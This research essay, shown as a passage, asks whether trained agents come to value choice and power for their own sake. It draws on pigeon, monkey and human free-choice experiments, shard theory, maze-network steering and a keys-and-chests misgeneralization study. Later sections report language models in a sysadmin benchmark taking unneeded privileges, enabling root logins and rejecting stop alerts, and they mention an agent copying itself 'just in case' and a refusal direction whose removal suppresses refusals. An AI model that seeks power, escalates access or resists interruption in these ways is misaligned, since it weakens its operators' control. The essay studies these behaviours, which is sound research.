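The usual design has two stages. In the first, the subject picks between a free option, which leads to a second stage where two or more responses can earn the reward, and a forced option, which leads to one where only a single response can. Voss and Homzie used such a design in 1970 and found that rats took a path with a choice of routes rather than a direct path to the same outcome.

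Most of the later animal work used pigeons. In *Freedom and knowledge*, Catania (1975) gave them two white keys to peck. At unpredictable times, pecks on one white key led to two lit keys that could produce food, while pecks on the other led to only one. The pigeons pecked more on the white key that led to two.

*Preference for Free Choice Over Forced Choice in Pigeons* (Catania and Sagvolden, 1980) found that pigeons preferred having several keys that led to food over having only one. Both options had four lit keys, because two lit keys differ from one in more than the choice they offer. Green keys led to food and red ones never did. The free option had three green keys and one red, and the forced option had one green and three red, so the two were equal in number of keys, variety of colors and information.

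In *Free-choice preference when one alternative is rarely or never chosen*, Catania, de Souza and Ono (2005) ran an even stricter test of whether birds prefer having an alternative that they never use. They taught five pigeons that a green key gave food after 20 seconds, a yellow key gave food after 40 seconds, and a red key gave none. They then offered green with yellow as the free option and green with red as the forced one. The birds pecked green almost exclusively in both, and one bird never pecked yellow or red. Their first-stage pecks still shifted toward the free option, though one bird's shift did not last.

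The effect was small, with typically about 52.5 percent of first-stage pecks going to the side with the free option. The yellow key had also produced food in training and the red key had not, so the birds may have liked the sight of yellow rather than the availability of a choice. Catania, de Souza and Ono reply that if each food key contributed value of its own, adding more keys should strengthen the preference, and it does not reliably do so. They think this also makes it harder to argue that pigeons learned the preference from choices that were rewarded. That second inference seems weaker, because pigeons that had learned to value a single feature, such as "more than one way to get food", would value two keys as much as five.

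Other experiments with birds have given mixed results. Goldsmith (2013), in *Choosing to Choose*, replicated Catania's finding with six hens, but two follow-up experiments with altered first stages produced a weaker preference for choice. In *The freedom to choose may be an artifact of a preference for spatial location* (2026), three of 11 pigeons preferred the free option, seven were roughly indifferent, and one preferred the forced option. Two of the three that preferred the free option also strongly favoured a key in one location. A bird that likes the left key can always peck it when it has a choice, so the free option is useful to it even though the food is the same.

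Monkeys' preference for choosing seems to depend on what happens when they don't choose. In one experiment, six capuchins and five rhesus monkeys earned food pellets by completing four computer tasks. One icon let the monkey choose the order of the tasks, and another repeated the order it had last chosen, so only the act of choosing differed. The capuchins picked the choice icon 53.5 percent of the time and the rhesus monkeys 51.9 percent, and no individual had a significant preference. When the second icon gave a random order instead, choosing let a monkey do its favourite tasks first. All 11 monkeys preferred choosing by their third pair of icons, with about 500 rounds for each pair.

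The researchers then returned to the repeated order, again with new icons. If the monkeys had come to value choosing in general while it was useful, the preference should have carried over. With the first pair of icons, only one of the 11 monkeys preferred choosing. By the third pair, four of the five rhesus monkeys did, but none of the capuchins. Some carry-over may have been hidden at first because the monkeys needed time to learn what the new icons meant. But the earlier usefulness of choosing does not easily explain a preference that grew while choosing was useless.

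People show the preference more readily. *Choice versus no choice*, a 2024 review of behavioural experiments, found that 103 of 131 participants preferred to choose, eight preferred not to, and 20 had no preference. In questionnaires by Bown, Read and Summers (2003), people favoured options that included a further choice, even in imagined situations. Leotti and Delgado scanned people's brains and found more activity in reward-related regions when people expected to choose than when they expected not to, as Ly, Wang and colleagues recount in *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control* (2019). A similar experiment found the same when the only possible outcome was losing money.

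The preference also has limits. Goldsmith describes experiments by Suzuki in which people earned points exchangeable for money. They preferred having a choice when it paid at least as much as having none, but not when it paid less. Pigeons even avoid some choices. Goldsmith also describes a study by Hayes and colleagues in which pigeons could have either one key, which gave delayed but longer access to food, or that key and a second, which gave immediate but brief access. As the immediate meal got smaller, the birds came to prefer having only the delayed one, apparently because they would otherwise have given in to temptation.

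### What people give up for a choice

The most informative human experiments measured what people would give up to be able to choose. *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes and the controllability of the environment* (Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues, 2023) used abstract pictures, each with its own chance of producing a reward. The free option let participants pick one of two pictures, while the forced option made them take a third. In training, they tried both options equally often and learned which pictures produced rewards. The researchers told them that the chances would stay the same in the test.

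The first experiment had 58 participants, and the second had 36 others.

| | Better picture in the free option | Other picture in the free option | Forced picture | Participants chose the free option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, low | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 65% |
| Experiment 1, medium | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 62% |
| Experiment 1, high | 1 | 0 | 1 | 66% |
| Experiment 2, equal | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 68% |
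| Experiment 2, forced slightly better | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 49% |
| Experiment 2, forced much better | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 39% |

(Ten people in the first experiment had four slightly different sets of chances, which the researchers pooled with the rest.) In the third row, the forced picture always gave a reward, so choosing could only introduce mistakes. Participants made a few, earning a reward on 98.9 percent of free trials compared with 100 percent of forced ones. They still opted to choose for themselves about two thirds of the time.

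Munuera and colleagues estimate from the second experiment that people are indifferent between the free option and the forced picture when the forced picture is rewarded with probability 0.88, about 17 percent higher than the probability for the better picture in the free option. Even when the forced picture's probability was 0.95, 32 of the 36 participants sometimes took the free option. They gave up at least 0.2 rewards on average each time, so taking it 39 percent of the time lost them about 8 percent of the rewards they could have earned.

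However, the rewards participants gave up were mostly symbolic. Each reward was a green euro sign on a screen, and participants received 40 euros however many they earned. The researchers had told them that 10 of the 40 euros depended on performing all trials correctly, and most said this motivated them, but no participant could work out how much money a single choice cost. Munuera and colleagues expect that large direct payments would eventually eliminate the preference in most people.

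In a third experiment, the same 36 people chose between pictures that all paid with probability 0.75, so their choices did not affect their chance of being paid. They could control only which picture they got, and in some blocks the researchers weakened that control by having the computer swap the selected picture for the other one on 15 or 30 percent of trials. Without swaps, people took the free option 69 percent of the time. The two swap rates lowered this by 2.4 and 5.4 percentage points respectively, but the effect was not statistically significant.

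The swaps did change how people behaved from one trial to the next. When swaps were common, participants were less likely to switch to the free option after a forced trial, but just as likely to choose it again after a free one. If they got the picture they had selected, they tended to select it again after a reward and change after a failure. After a swap, they mostly repeated their selection whether or not they had been rewarded. Munuera and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to hold on to control. An agent that had learned what control was worth in this task would have stopped caring about it, since all the pictures gave equal rewards.

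### Disappearing doors and decision rights

Open options matter most when an agent is about to lose them. In *Keeping Doors Open* (2004), Jiwoong Shin and Dan Ariely had people play a computer game in which they earned small sums by clicking inside rooms behind three doors. In one version, a door shrank and eventually disappeared if the player ignored it. Players then used clicks, and in some versions money, to keep doors they otherwise had little interest in, even when they knew what the rooms paid.

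In Shin and Ariely's last experiment, players tried to save doors from disappearing even though they could bring them back, so losing one would not have reduced their real flexibility. Shin and Ariely took this as initial evidence that people keep options open because they dislike losing things, rather than because they want flexibility. An agent that disliked losing things would defend the options it had but would not necessarily look for new ones.

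In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz measured how much people would give up to keep control of a decision. Each participant could make a decision that affected their own and a partner's earnings, or hand it to the partner. The researchers found the terms on which the participant was indifferent between keeping the decision and handing it over. Each option amounted to a lottery over payments, so they later asked the same person to value both lotteries with no decision attached. If the person valued the lottery from handing over more highly, the difference was what they had been willing to give up for the right to decide. A large majority of participants gave up something.

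Risk attitudes cannot easily explain this result, because the same person valued both lotteries. But keeping a decision also stops somebody else from making it, and people might pay for that even if they do not care about controlling a computer or a slot machine.

### Earning more than one can use

*Overearning* (Hsee and colleagues, 2013) is the closest human counterpart to the eleventh key because it involves working for a useless resource, whereas having a useless choice usually takes no effort. For five minutes, participants could relax to pleasant music or earn chocolates by pressing a key that played an unpleasant noise. For the next five minutes they could eat what they had earned, but they could not take any home. People who earned chocolate at a high rate collected about 11 pieces on average and ate about four.

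People with a low rate of pay put up with about as much noise as those with a high one, though they earned far less, which suggests that a high value placed on chocolate doesn't explain the results. Hsee and colleagues conclude that people work until they feel tired rather than until they have enough, and call this mindless accumulation. This is more like a trained agent whose actor has a habit of collecting than one whose critic overrates what the agent collects. People might also have been unsure how much they would want to eat, but an error of more than a factor of two would be large.

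Carder and Berkowitz (1970) found in *Rats' preference for earned in comparison with free food* that rats preferred working for food to getting it free, as long as the work was not too hard. The rats may have come to like an action that had always led to food. They did not store up food they could not eat, so this is evidence about attachment to a means of getting a resource rather than to the resource itself.

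Psychologists have a standard account of how people come to value money. In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), B. F. Skinner treated money as a generalised reinforcer, a secondary reward that leads to many basic ones. Like Schopenhauer, he traced its lasting appeal to the range of wants it can meet. He went further and held that generalised reinforcers eventually work even when no basic reward follows. His example, like Mill's, was the miser.

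The first part of this account is close to the K-task model. The second part does not follow from that model, because a learner that keeps encountering money that buys nothing should gradually stop valuing it. Real misers rarely have that experience, because their money would still buy things if they spent it, so they are a poor test of whether people keep valuing something truly useless.

### Why subjects might prefer a choice

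Curiosity could explain an initial preference for the free option, but that preference should fade as the animal or person learns what the pictures or keys do. In the experiments of Munuera and colleagues, the preference was present from the first test trials and did not decline. Novelty does affect pigeons, however. In one experiment, pigeons that had recently had only one kind of second stage shifted toward the kind they had not had, and this recent experience affected them more than whether the stage offered a choice.

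A taste for variety does not explain the human results either. In the third experiment, the forced option gave more variety than the free one, because the computer picked between two pictures at random, yet people preferred to pick for themselves. Hedging, or keeping a spare option in case the first one fails, would make sense if the chances could change. The researchers had ruled that out for their human participants, but they cannot tell a pigeon that the green key will keep working. A bird that values a second food key as a backup is making a reasonable guess, like the K-task agent that cannot tell where a resource is usable.

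The maximisation bias of Q-learning would also make choices look better than they are, but the bias should disappear when one picture always gives a reward and the other never does. The 66 percent preference in that condition counts against the bias as a general explanation.

Munuera and colleagues got a better fit from a learning model with two additions. One is a fixed bonus for rewards that people earn through their own choices. The other is a weight β on the best outcome of a choice, with the rest of the weight on the worst. In simplified form, the free option is worth

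β × best + (1 − β) × worst + bonus

A cautious person might have a β of 0.8 and a bonus of 0.1. When every picture pays half the time, the free option is worth 0.6 and the forced one 0.5, so this person prefers to choose. At the medium setting both are worth 0.75. When one picture always pays and the other never does, the free option is worth 0.9 and the forced one 1, so the person avoids choosing. This pessimistic pattern was the best fit for 16 of the 58 participants. Their liking for choice fell as a wrong choice lost them more reward, while it rose among the others, so the averages in the table barely change.

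Modelling 33 of the 41 people who generally preferred to choose required the bonus. The bonus describes the preference but doesn't explain where it comes from. It is part of the reward itself, like a designer's built-in reward for holding keys, so experience never corrects it. But a preference that lasts through 40 or 50 trials could equally be a learned value that has not yet had time to fade.

### Learning more from one's own choices

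Jeffrey Cockburn, Anne Collins and Michael Frank proposed a more specific mechanism in *A Reinforcement Learning Mechanism Responsible for the Valuation of Free Choice* (2014). They suggest that when a person has chosen freely, the brain amplifies positive prediction errors, the signals that a result was better than expected. The person would therefore learn more from a reward after a free choice than from the same reward after a forced one. As evidence, they found that people overvalued freely chosen options mainly when those options had usually led to a reward, and that the effect varied with a gene linked to learning through dopamine.

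The arithmetic of a simple version shows how this could inflate value. Suppose an option pays 1 with probability p. The learner uses a learning rate of a when the result is better than expected and b when it is worse. The estimate settles where the upward and downward corrections balance:

V = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

After forced choices a and b are equal, and V is simply p. If free choices double a, an option that pays half the time settles at 0.67, and one that pays three quarters of the time settles at 0.86. Temporal-difference learning then passes this excess back to whatever announced the choice. (The formula would also inflate options that seldom pay, so it is only a rough sketch of what Cockburn and colleagues propose.)

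When p is 1, however, the estimate settles at 1 whatever the learning rates. The free option's estimate gets there sooner, so people might prefer that option early on, but the advantage should disappear with experience. Munuera and colleagues found a steady preference in this condition. They point out that a bonus and unequal learning rates are hard to tell apart in practice, and they did not design their experiments to do so. Their finding that people ignored rewards after a swap fits the idea that people learn more from rewards that follow from their own choices. *The influence of reward and loss outcomes after free- and forced-tasks on voluntary task choice*, a 2024 paper, also fits this idea, since rewards affected later choices more after freely chosen tasks in two of its four experiments.

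This account treats the preference for choice as learned, but it differs from the argument about shared features, in which choice gains value because having a choice has led to better results. According to Cockburn and colleagues, choice could gain value even if choosing had never helped, because the learner gives too much credit to rewards that follow its own choices. Ordinary temporal-difference learning has no separate learning rate for free choices, so if their explanation is right for people, it gives no reason to expect a network trained that way to share the preference.

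### Learned or innate?

Evolution could also have directly produced a preference for having a choice. Giovanni and Liljeholm (2026), in *Substance use and the value of control*, suggest that this preference may give animals a selective advantage. Catania and Sagvolden thought the pigeons' preference could have evolved, or could have been learned if the birds found that what they wanted at a given moment was more often available when they had a choice.

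To tell whether the preference is innate or learned, researchers have to control the subject's history with choices. An innate preference should appear before choosing has ever been useful, whereas a learned one should be stronger in subjects who have benefited from choosing and should fade when choosing stays useless. The review of behavioural experiments reports that a person's history of reward shifts the preference, and that the preference often does not last. Both results suggest that it is at least partly learned.

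*Control and Effort Costs Influence the Motivational Consequences of Choice* (Sullivan-Toole, Richey and Tricomi, 2017) came closest to showing that value spreads from useful choices to useless ones. Students played a game in which they charged a weapon by tapping a key, and some weapons needed more taps than others. On some trials they chose between two weapons that needed about the same number of taps, so the choice gave them no control over their effort. This kind of choice did not improve motivation in games where it was the only kind offered, but it had a positive effect in a game that also let students choose between easy and hard weapons.

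The K-task model would predict this if "I get to choose" is a shared feature. But the two games had different players, and the students did not know how the weapons' colours related to effort. They may have believed that every choice gave them some control, in which case they still valued choice as a means.

Beliefs could explain the findings on early experience too. Ly and colleagues describe young monkeys that could control when they received treats and later coped more actively with stress. Others received treats regardless of what they did, and became more anxious and less willing to explore. In other experiments, animals that could not escape electric shocks later failed to escape new ones that they could have avoided. The effects of experience with control carry over to new situations, but this may be because animals learn whether to expect their actions to work. An animal that expects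 its actions to work has a good reason to act even if it places no value on control itself.

The evidence from animals is therefore most useful for understanding trained networks where the preference is learned, but researchers have isolated learned preferences least well. A network that starts from random weights has no evolved liking for choice, though a language model is a harder case because it learns from text by people who do have one. Animals also come to the laboratory with experience of choices that mattered, and even a bird new to experiments has chosen where to peck for grain. With networks, researchers could train one group where choosing increases reward and another where it never does, then offer both groups a free and a forced option with the same reward and unfamiliar icons.

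## Is the result one drive for power or many habits tied to contexts?

Suppose an agent gathers spare keys in mazes and hoards cash when it trades. It might have one general want for power behind both behaviors, or two unrelated habits, one for keys and one for cash, that an observer would call power-seeking. In the K-task model, the shared weight corresponds to the general want and the narrow weights to the habits, so an agent could easily have some of each. The proportions matter because a habit mostly affects behavior in the settings where the agent learned it, while a general want would also affect behavior in settings that the agent's designers never considered.

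### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory is the best-known account of values as habits. In this theory, a value is a "shard", a learned influence on decisions that is active in the contexts where it was reinforced. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The brain registers a reward and strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. Over time these thoughts form a friendship shard. Several shards can be active at once, and each pushes decisions toward the kind of plan that led to reward before. *Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, extends the idea to reinforcement learning agents in general.

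An agent of this kind could have a key shard activated by doors and a cash shard activated by prices. The theory also allows for a power shard, and Turner's argument for intrinsic power-seeking predicts one. A narrow habit is enough to explain his mild example, the agent that reserves too much computing capacity. In his more dangerous example, an agent copies itself to other machines "just in case" something happens to the original, and reasons that this is in the user's interest. That behavior probably requires something broader, since few training tasks would reward an agent for copying itself.

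Shard theory implies that an agent's values stay tied to cues, but a cue such as "this would be useful to have" is present in almost every situation. The theory therefore leaves open how general a desire for power would be.

### Wrapper minds

*wrapper-minds are the enemy* (nostalgebraist, 2022) describes the opposite extreme, a "wrapper mind" whose whole intelligence serves one fixed goal that its own thinking can never revise. People can revise their goals. A child who loves spaceships at eight may love engineering at eighteen and theoretical physics at thirty. A wrapper mind would learn everything the thirty-year-old knows and use it to serve the eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship. In nostalgebraist's view, such minds would be a disaster but are not inevitable, since neither people nor most trained networks seem to have this structure.

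The main argument that training would produce agents with a single goal relies on the variety of situations they face. If situations vary enough, an agent with limited memory cannot store a habit for each one. It has to invent new habits as it goes, and it needs a goal to guide the invention. Any goal that differs from the reward will reduce the agent's reward in some situation, and training will then weaken that goal. With enough variety, the agent should therefore end up pursuing the reward, or something very close to it, in every situation.

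Critics reply that the ability to invent plans could be a general tool that works for whatever goal the agent has at the moment. Training would then improve the tool without giving the agent a fixed goal. An agent that understood its training could also earn full reward while wanting something else, and no update would correct it. In the comments on nostalgebraist's post, Turner asked why anyone should expect a single goal that is active in every context when, as far as he knew, nobody had ever observed one, and he offered to bet on it.

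If the argument from variety works, it counts against a general drive for power as much as against separate habits. An agent with one goal gathers resources where they serve that goal and leaves behind keys it doesn't need. The training pressure that removes its other distractions would also stop it from valuing keys for their own sake, at least if training included situations where fetching a useless key made the agent do worse.

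Power could still become the agent's overall goal if the agent generalised from its own behaviour. It might notice that it gathers keys, cash and computing time, and conclude that it wants power itself. Some defenders of the wrapper-mind picture describe a similar process in people, who start out avoiding death, caring for their families and amassing resources for the tribe, and eventually combine these aims into something like "human prosperity is important". But in that example, resources end up as a means to prosperity. Reflection can also end a habit, as when someone notices that he has been saving old string for years and throws it out.

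Consistent behaviour would not prove that an agent has a single goal. Pope suggests in the same discussion that a compromise among many values could produce a joint policy, which might look like the pursuit of one goal. An agent is also not safe just because its goals depend on context. Another participant, Donald Hobson, imagines an AI that makes as many paperclips as it can until it sees a walrus wearing a hat, then makes as many staples as it can.

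### What each picture predicts

The podcast AXRP (2023), in an interview with Pope, presented the choice as between ruthless optimisation and a "mishmash of contextually activated desires". For power-seeking, there are three possibilities: an agent may have a single drive for power, many habits tied to contexts, or a single other goal for which power is only a means.

| Test | Separate habits | General drive for power | Some other single goal |
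|---|---|---|---|
| Compare many agents in two unrelated settings | Power-seeking in one setting says little about the other | Agents that seek more power in one seek more in the other | Agents seek power wherever it serves their goal |
| Change one internal direction | Power-seeking changes in one setting | It changes in every setting | It changes everywhere only if the edit affects the goal or the planning |
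| Remove the usual cues from one setting | It stops there and continues elsewhere | Little changes | It stops only if power no longer looks useful |

The K-task model quantifies the last row. After nine useful tasks, an agent that loses the cue for its current task still values the resource at 0.9 because the shared weight remains. An agent with only narrow weights would value it at 0.

For the first row, suppose each agent's tendency to seek power in a setting is the sum of a general part G and a part C that is specific to the setting and independent of everything else. If C varies equally in both settings, the correlation between them is

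Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(C))

The correlation is 0.8 if the general part accounts for four fifths of the variation between agents, and zero if agents have only separate habits. But a high correlation could have other causes. Agents that are more persistent or less obedient might take more than they need in every setting without caring about power.

A general drive also needs a definite target, and Tarsney showed that no single ranking by power suits every goal. A trained agent would have to settle on a cruder measure, such as money or permissions, so its drive would be only as general as that measure.

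### A network with two goals

The maze network that Turner cited against Krakovna and Kramar had learned two goals, reaching the cheese and heading for the top right corner. Langosco and colleagues had trained the 3.5-million-parameter network on random mazes with the cheese always within a five-by-five area in that corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues investigated what determined which goal it pursued. Turner supervised the project.

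The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of these, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model that used three distances, including the distance from the split to the cheese, predicted the outcome correctly 82.4 percent of the time. Straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps, which suggests that seeing cheese nearby prompted the network to pursue it.

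This is roughly what shard theory predicts, since the network had two goals and features of the maze helped decide between them. But the model eliminated less than two fifths of the wrong guesses, so much of the network's choice remained unexplained. Training had also put no pressure on the network to rank or combine the two goals, because the cheese and the corner had always been in nearly the same place.

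About halfway through the network, the activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that corresponds to the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues found that in 11 of these channels, high numbers marked the position of the cheese. To test whether the network used these channels, they replaced the activity in all 11 with activity from a different maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the network's preferred move at the split changed in 40 percent of cases. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in only 11 percent.

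They could also redirect the network by setting a single number out of 32,768, in one of the channels, to a high value. The network then often went to the matching place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. Even editing all 11 channels was less effective than moving the cheese itself, so other parts of the network probably track the cheese too.

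In another experiment, Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector", the network's activity with cheese in the maze minus its activity without. Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A vector for the top right corner drew the network toward that corner when added but had no effect when subtracted. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the corner vector produced both effects, which suggests that the two goals depend on partly separate mechanisms.

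An edit can change an agent's behaviour without changing what it values. Subtracting the cheese vector was often equivalent to hiding the cheese from the network, so the edit may have stopped the network from detecting the cheese without changing how much the agent valued it. Suppressing a "power direction" in a language model would be ambiguous in the same way, because a model that no longer detects an opportunity to gain power will not take it. Cheese, like the coloured shapes in Brown and Young's mazes, is also a direct source of reward rather than a resource.

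### Looking for one direction in language models

Some tendencies of language models depend on a single direction in the model's internal activity across many contexts. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) recounts the best-known example, refusal. Arditi and colleagues found that removing one direction suppresses a model's refusals, while adding it can make the model refuse harmless requests. The 2026 paper reports a similar direction for the decision to use an external tool. The researchers derived it from one controlled set of requests, and it still worked with new tasks, interfaces and forms of request. In some tests, though, they first adjusted its strength using examples from the new domain.

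Models presumably learn both tendencies from training on a very wide range of requests. If training rewarded acquiring resources in an equally wide range of tasks, it would not be surprising to find a single direction for that too.

But a vector that affects power-seeking in every context would not be enough to show that the model has a general drive for power, because the vector could combine several specific features, as a probe can. Suppose a model has nine power-seeking habits, each with its own direction at right angles to the others. A vector that averages equally strong examples of all nine has a cosine similarity of 0.33 with each habit, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. If the habits shared one direction, the similarity would be 1. Adding the averaged vector would strengthen all nine habits a little, even though the model has no general drive.

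Braun measured this kind of agreement between individual examples and their average, and found that steering was more reliable where agreement was higher. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, studied six models and 38 sets of questions about personality, truthfulness and safety. They divided the squared distance between the models' average activity for the two kinds of answer by the spread within each kind. This ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly steering affected the models' answers. In artificial data with a known true direction, the ratio also tracked how closely the steering vector matched that direction.

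These measures could help distinguish one drive from many habits, but a transfer test like the one for probes would be more convincing. If a vector derived only from decisions about computing quotas also changed how a model handled money and shutdown orders, nine unrelated habits could not explain the result.

### Is power-seeking consistent across tasks and prompts?

The most detailed recent figures come from *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026), which gave seven language models the job of administering a Linux computer. In each run, a model worked through the same ten tasks in one continuous session. A typical task was to create an account that could only read certain files. Each model did ten runs under each of four sets of instructions, making 2,800 tasks in total. Another language model judged whether the agent had taken more access or control than it needed. It flagged 51 tasks,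 and human reviewers confirmed 40 of them, or 1.4 percent of all tasks.

The judge also scored five forms of power-seeking separately. These are the average scores in percent, before any correction for the judge's errors:

| Model | Self-preservation | Increasing autonomy | Acquiring resources | Modifying the environment | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 |
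| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 7.5 | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.7 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Grok 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

A different model has the highest score in each column, and the average correlation between pairs of columns is only 0.07. If the models had a general drive for power that varied in strength from model to model, the correlations should be clearly positive. However, there are only seven models, and each score is based on a handful of incidents, so chance could hide a real correlation. The columns also cover different ways of gaining power within one kind of work, whereas the two explanations differ mainly in what they imply about behavior across unrelated settings.

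Changing the instructions made little difference overall. The judge flagged 14 of 700 tasks under plain instructions, and 7 when the instructions warned that the model would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70 percent of its tests. It flagged 15 when the instructions instead announced a review for shortcuts, and 15 when they contained both warnings.

Individual models did react to the threat. Claude Opus 4.6 went back to repair failed tasks much more often and said openly that it was trying to get above 70 percent, but it never concealed anything or escalated its own privileges. Self-preservation that becomes much rarer without the threat is consistent with a habit tied to a cue. It is equally consistent with an agent that has instrumental reasons to preserve itself, because such an agent has little reason to worry about termination until somebody mentions it.

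Azarm and colleagues also sent the models a security alert that told them to abandon their current task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 percent of these alerts because it took them for attempts to trick it, even though they contained the correct code. GPT-5 mini, which had the highest score for acquiring resources, hardly ever resisted. So resisting interruption and acquiring resources did not go together in these models. However, a model that resists because it suspects a trick may not be seeking power.

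Much of the behavior the judge flagged seems to have occurred on difficult tasks. It flagged 8.7 percent of the tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0 percent of those that took five or fewer. Gemini 2.5 Pro often started the next task in the queue before it had received the instructions, which Azarm and colleagues attribute partly to hallucination. Persistence and confusion could raise a model's scores in many settings even if the model had no drive for power.

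Stated preferences give a different picture. *Utility Engineering* (2025) estimated how much various models value different outcomes, gave each outcome a score for power, and correlated the two. Models of all levels of ability had a moderately high preference for power without coercion. All but a few of the more capable models were strongly averse to power that depends on physical force. A single drive for power should favour both kinds. Either these models do not value power as such, or something else, perhaps safety training, outweighs the drive when force is involved.

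A model's answers to questions about power are only indirect evidence of how it would act, as is most of the data behind steering vectors. *Cortex* (2026), for example, grades responses for power-seeking by whether they show a desire for more power or acknowledge that having influence is valuable. No published study seems to have tested the same models on unrelated jobs, such as trading, programming and negotiation, and under several personas, to see whether those that take too much in one setting also do so in others.

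### Turner's two predictions

Turner's first prediction is that agents will be easier to steer toward power than toward other goals. He compares this to sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter users and echo their views. Many training tasks reward a chatbot for winning approval, and he says chatbots are easier to steer into sycophancy than out of it. If many tasks also reward gaining power, the same should happen with power.

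The existing results do not test this. In a check on their method, Azarm and colleagues explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges and to persist when told to stop, and the judge found power-seeking in all 40 runs. But they did not test instructions to pursue an unrelated goal, which the model might have followed just as readily. Steering vectors would allow a fairer comparison, as long as researchers account for how cleanly each set of questions separates its two kinds of answer. Otherwise, power could appear unusually easy to steer toward just because the questions about it were clearer. The maze network is another reason for caution. It was easy to steer away from cheese and toward the corner, but hard to steer toward cheese or away from the corner, although training had rewarded both goals in the same episodes.

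His other prediction is that agents will seek power in unfamiliar settings, but in ways that do not seem to belong to a larger plan. The incidents in *SysAdmin* fit that description. Models enabled remote logins for the root account, raised a user's permissions or started work nobody had assigned, and none of this appears to have led to anything further. But the support is weak, because the incidents were rare and simple mistakes would look the same. Each task also ended after at most 25 turns, which left little room for a larger plan. It is also unclear how unfamiliar the tasks were, since these models had probably practised a lot of similar work in training.

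Researchers could look for the statistical bias that Turner expects by counting how often agents take permissions they do not need and how often they give up permissions they will need later. A careless agent should sometimes make each error. If agents on unfamiliar tasks made the first error far more often, even when both were equally easy to make and equally harmful to the task, carelessness alone would not explain it. Repeating the count with money, computing time and access to data would show whether the same agents are biased each time.

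## Do trained agents go after resources and options they cannot use?

Matthew Barnett proposed the game of keys and chests in 2019, and Langosco and colleagues built it and trained agents on it. It resembles the case of the eleventh key more closely than the chess and animal experiments do, because the agent learns in mazes where keys are scarce and then moves to mazes where many keys are useless.

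### Keys and Chests

The rules were the same as in the chest game, and the agent saw randomly generated mazes as images. The training mazes contained twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having, but the test mazes reversed that ratio, so half the keys had no chest to open.

In the test mazes, agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in the top right corner, and left the remaining chests closed. Langosco and colleagues describe the agents' learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They do not say how often the behaviour occurred.

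One reason they suggest is that keys are a less sparse signal than chests but were still correlated with reward in training. Keys come before chests, and an agent early in training will pick up many by accident that it never uses. Keys can't have greatly outnumbered rewards once an agent could finish the training mazes, because by then it opened one chest for every key.

Under the K-task model, the reason may be simpler. No training maze contained a spare key, so the agent never needed to distinguish keys it could use from keys it couldn't.

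The agent chased the displayed keys even though it already owned them. An agent that wanted to own keys would have no reason to do this. Walking toward a picture of a key looks more like a response to the sight of keys, which is closer to a habit than to valuing them as possessions.

The game also makes it hard to tell when a key is useless, because no key is marked as a spare. The agent has to compare the number of keys it holds with the number of chests left, which it never needed to do in training. An agent that collected too many keys may not have worked out that it had enough.

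### Adding spare keys to the training

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the game to study which training methods prevent this. Their usual training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and their test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests. They mixed mazes like the test mazes into training in proportions from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

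The standard method, domain randomization, draws each training maze at random from a fixed mixture. Agents trained this way did badly in the test mazes until about 10 percent of their training mazes had spare keys, though they were still competent in mazes where keys were scarce. An agent can use at most three keys in any test maze, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues also recorded how many keys the agents carried on average. This number fell as the agents' returns rose.

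They prove that training may not remove a preference for keys if only a small share of the mazes have spare keys. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and 1 percent of the mazes have spare keys, an agent that handles all the other mazes perfectly loses at most 0.01 on average, however badly it does in that 1 percent. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can therefore leave the preference unchanged.

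A lack of examples is probably not the main problem. Each agent trained for 400 million steps, so even with spare keys in only 1 percent of mazes, it would have spent roughly 4 million steps in those mazes. But the discount factor γ was 0.999, so a ten-step detour to a useless key reduces the value of the next chest by only about 1 percent. The agent loses much more only if it runs out of time, at 128 steps. Because the mistake was rare and often reduced the return only slightly, training did little to correct it. The K-task model predicts a larger benefit from a small number of worthless tasks because it describes training that continues until no error is left.

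The alternative is to choose training mazes by regret, the gap between the best possible return and the return the agent gets. A program called the adversary searches for mazes with high regret and gives the agent more of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the adversary always finds the worst mixture of mazes, and the agent comes within a small margin of minimising its regret on that mixture, then the agent's return on any other mixture will be within the same margin of the best possible.

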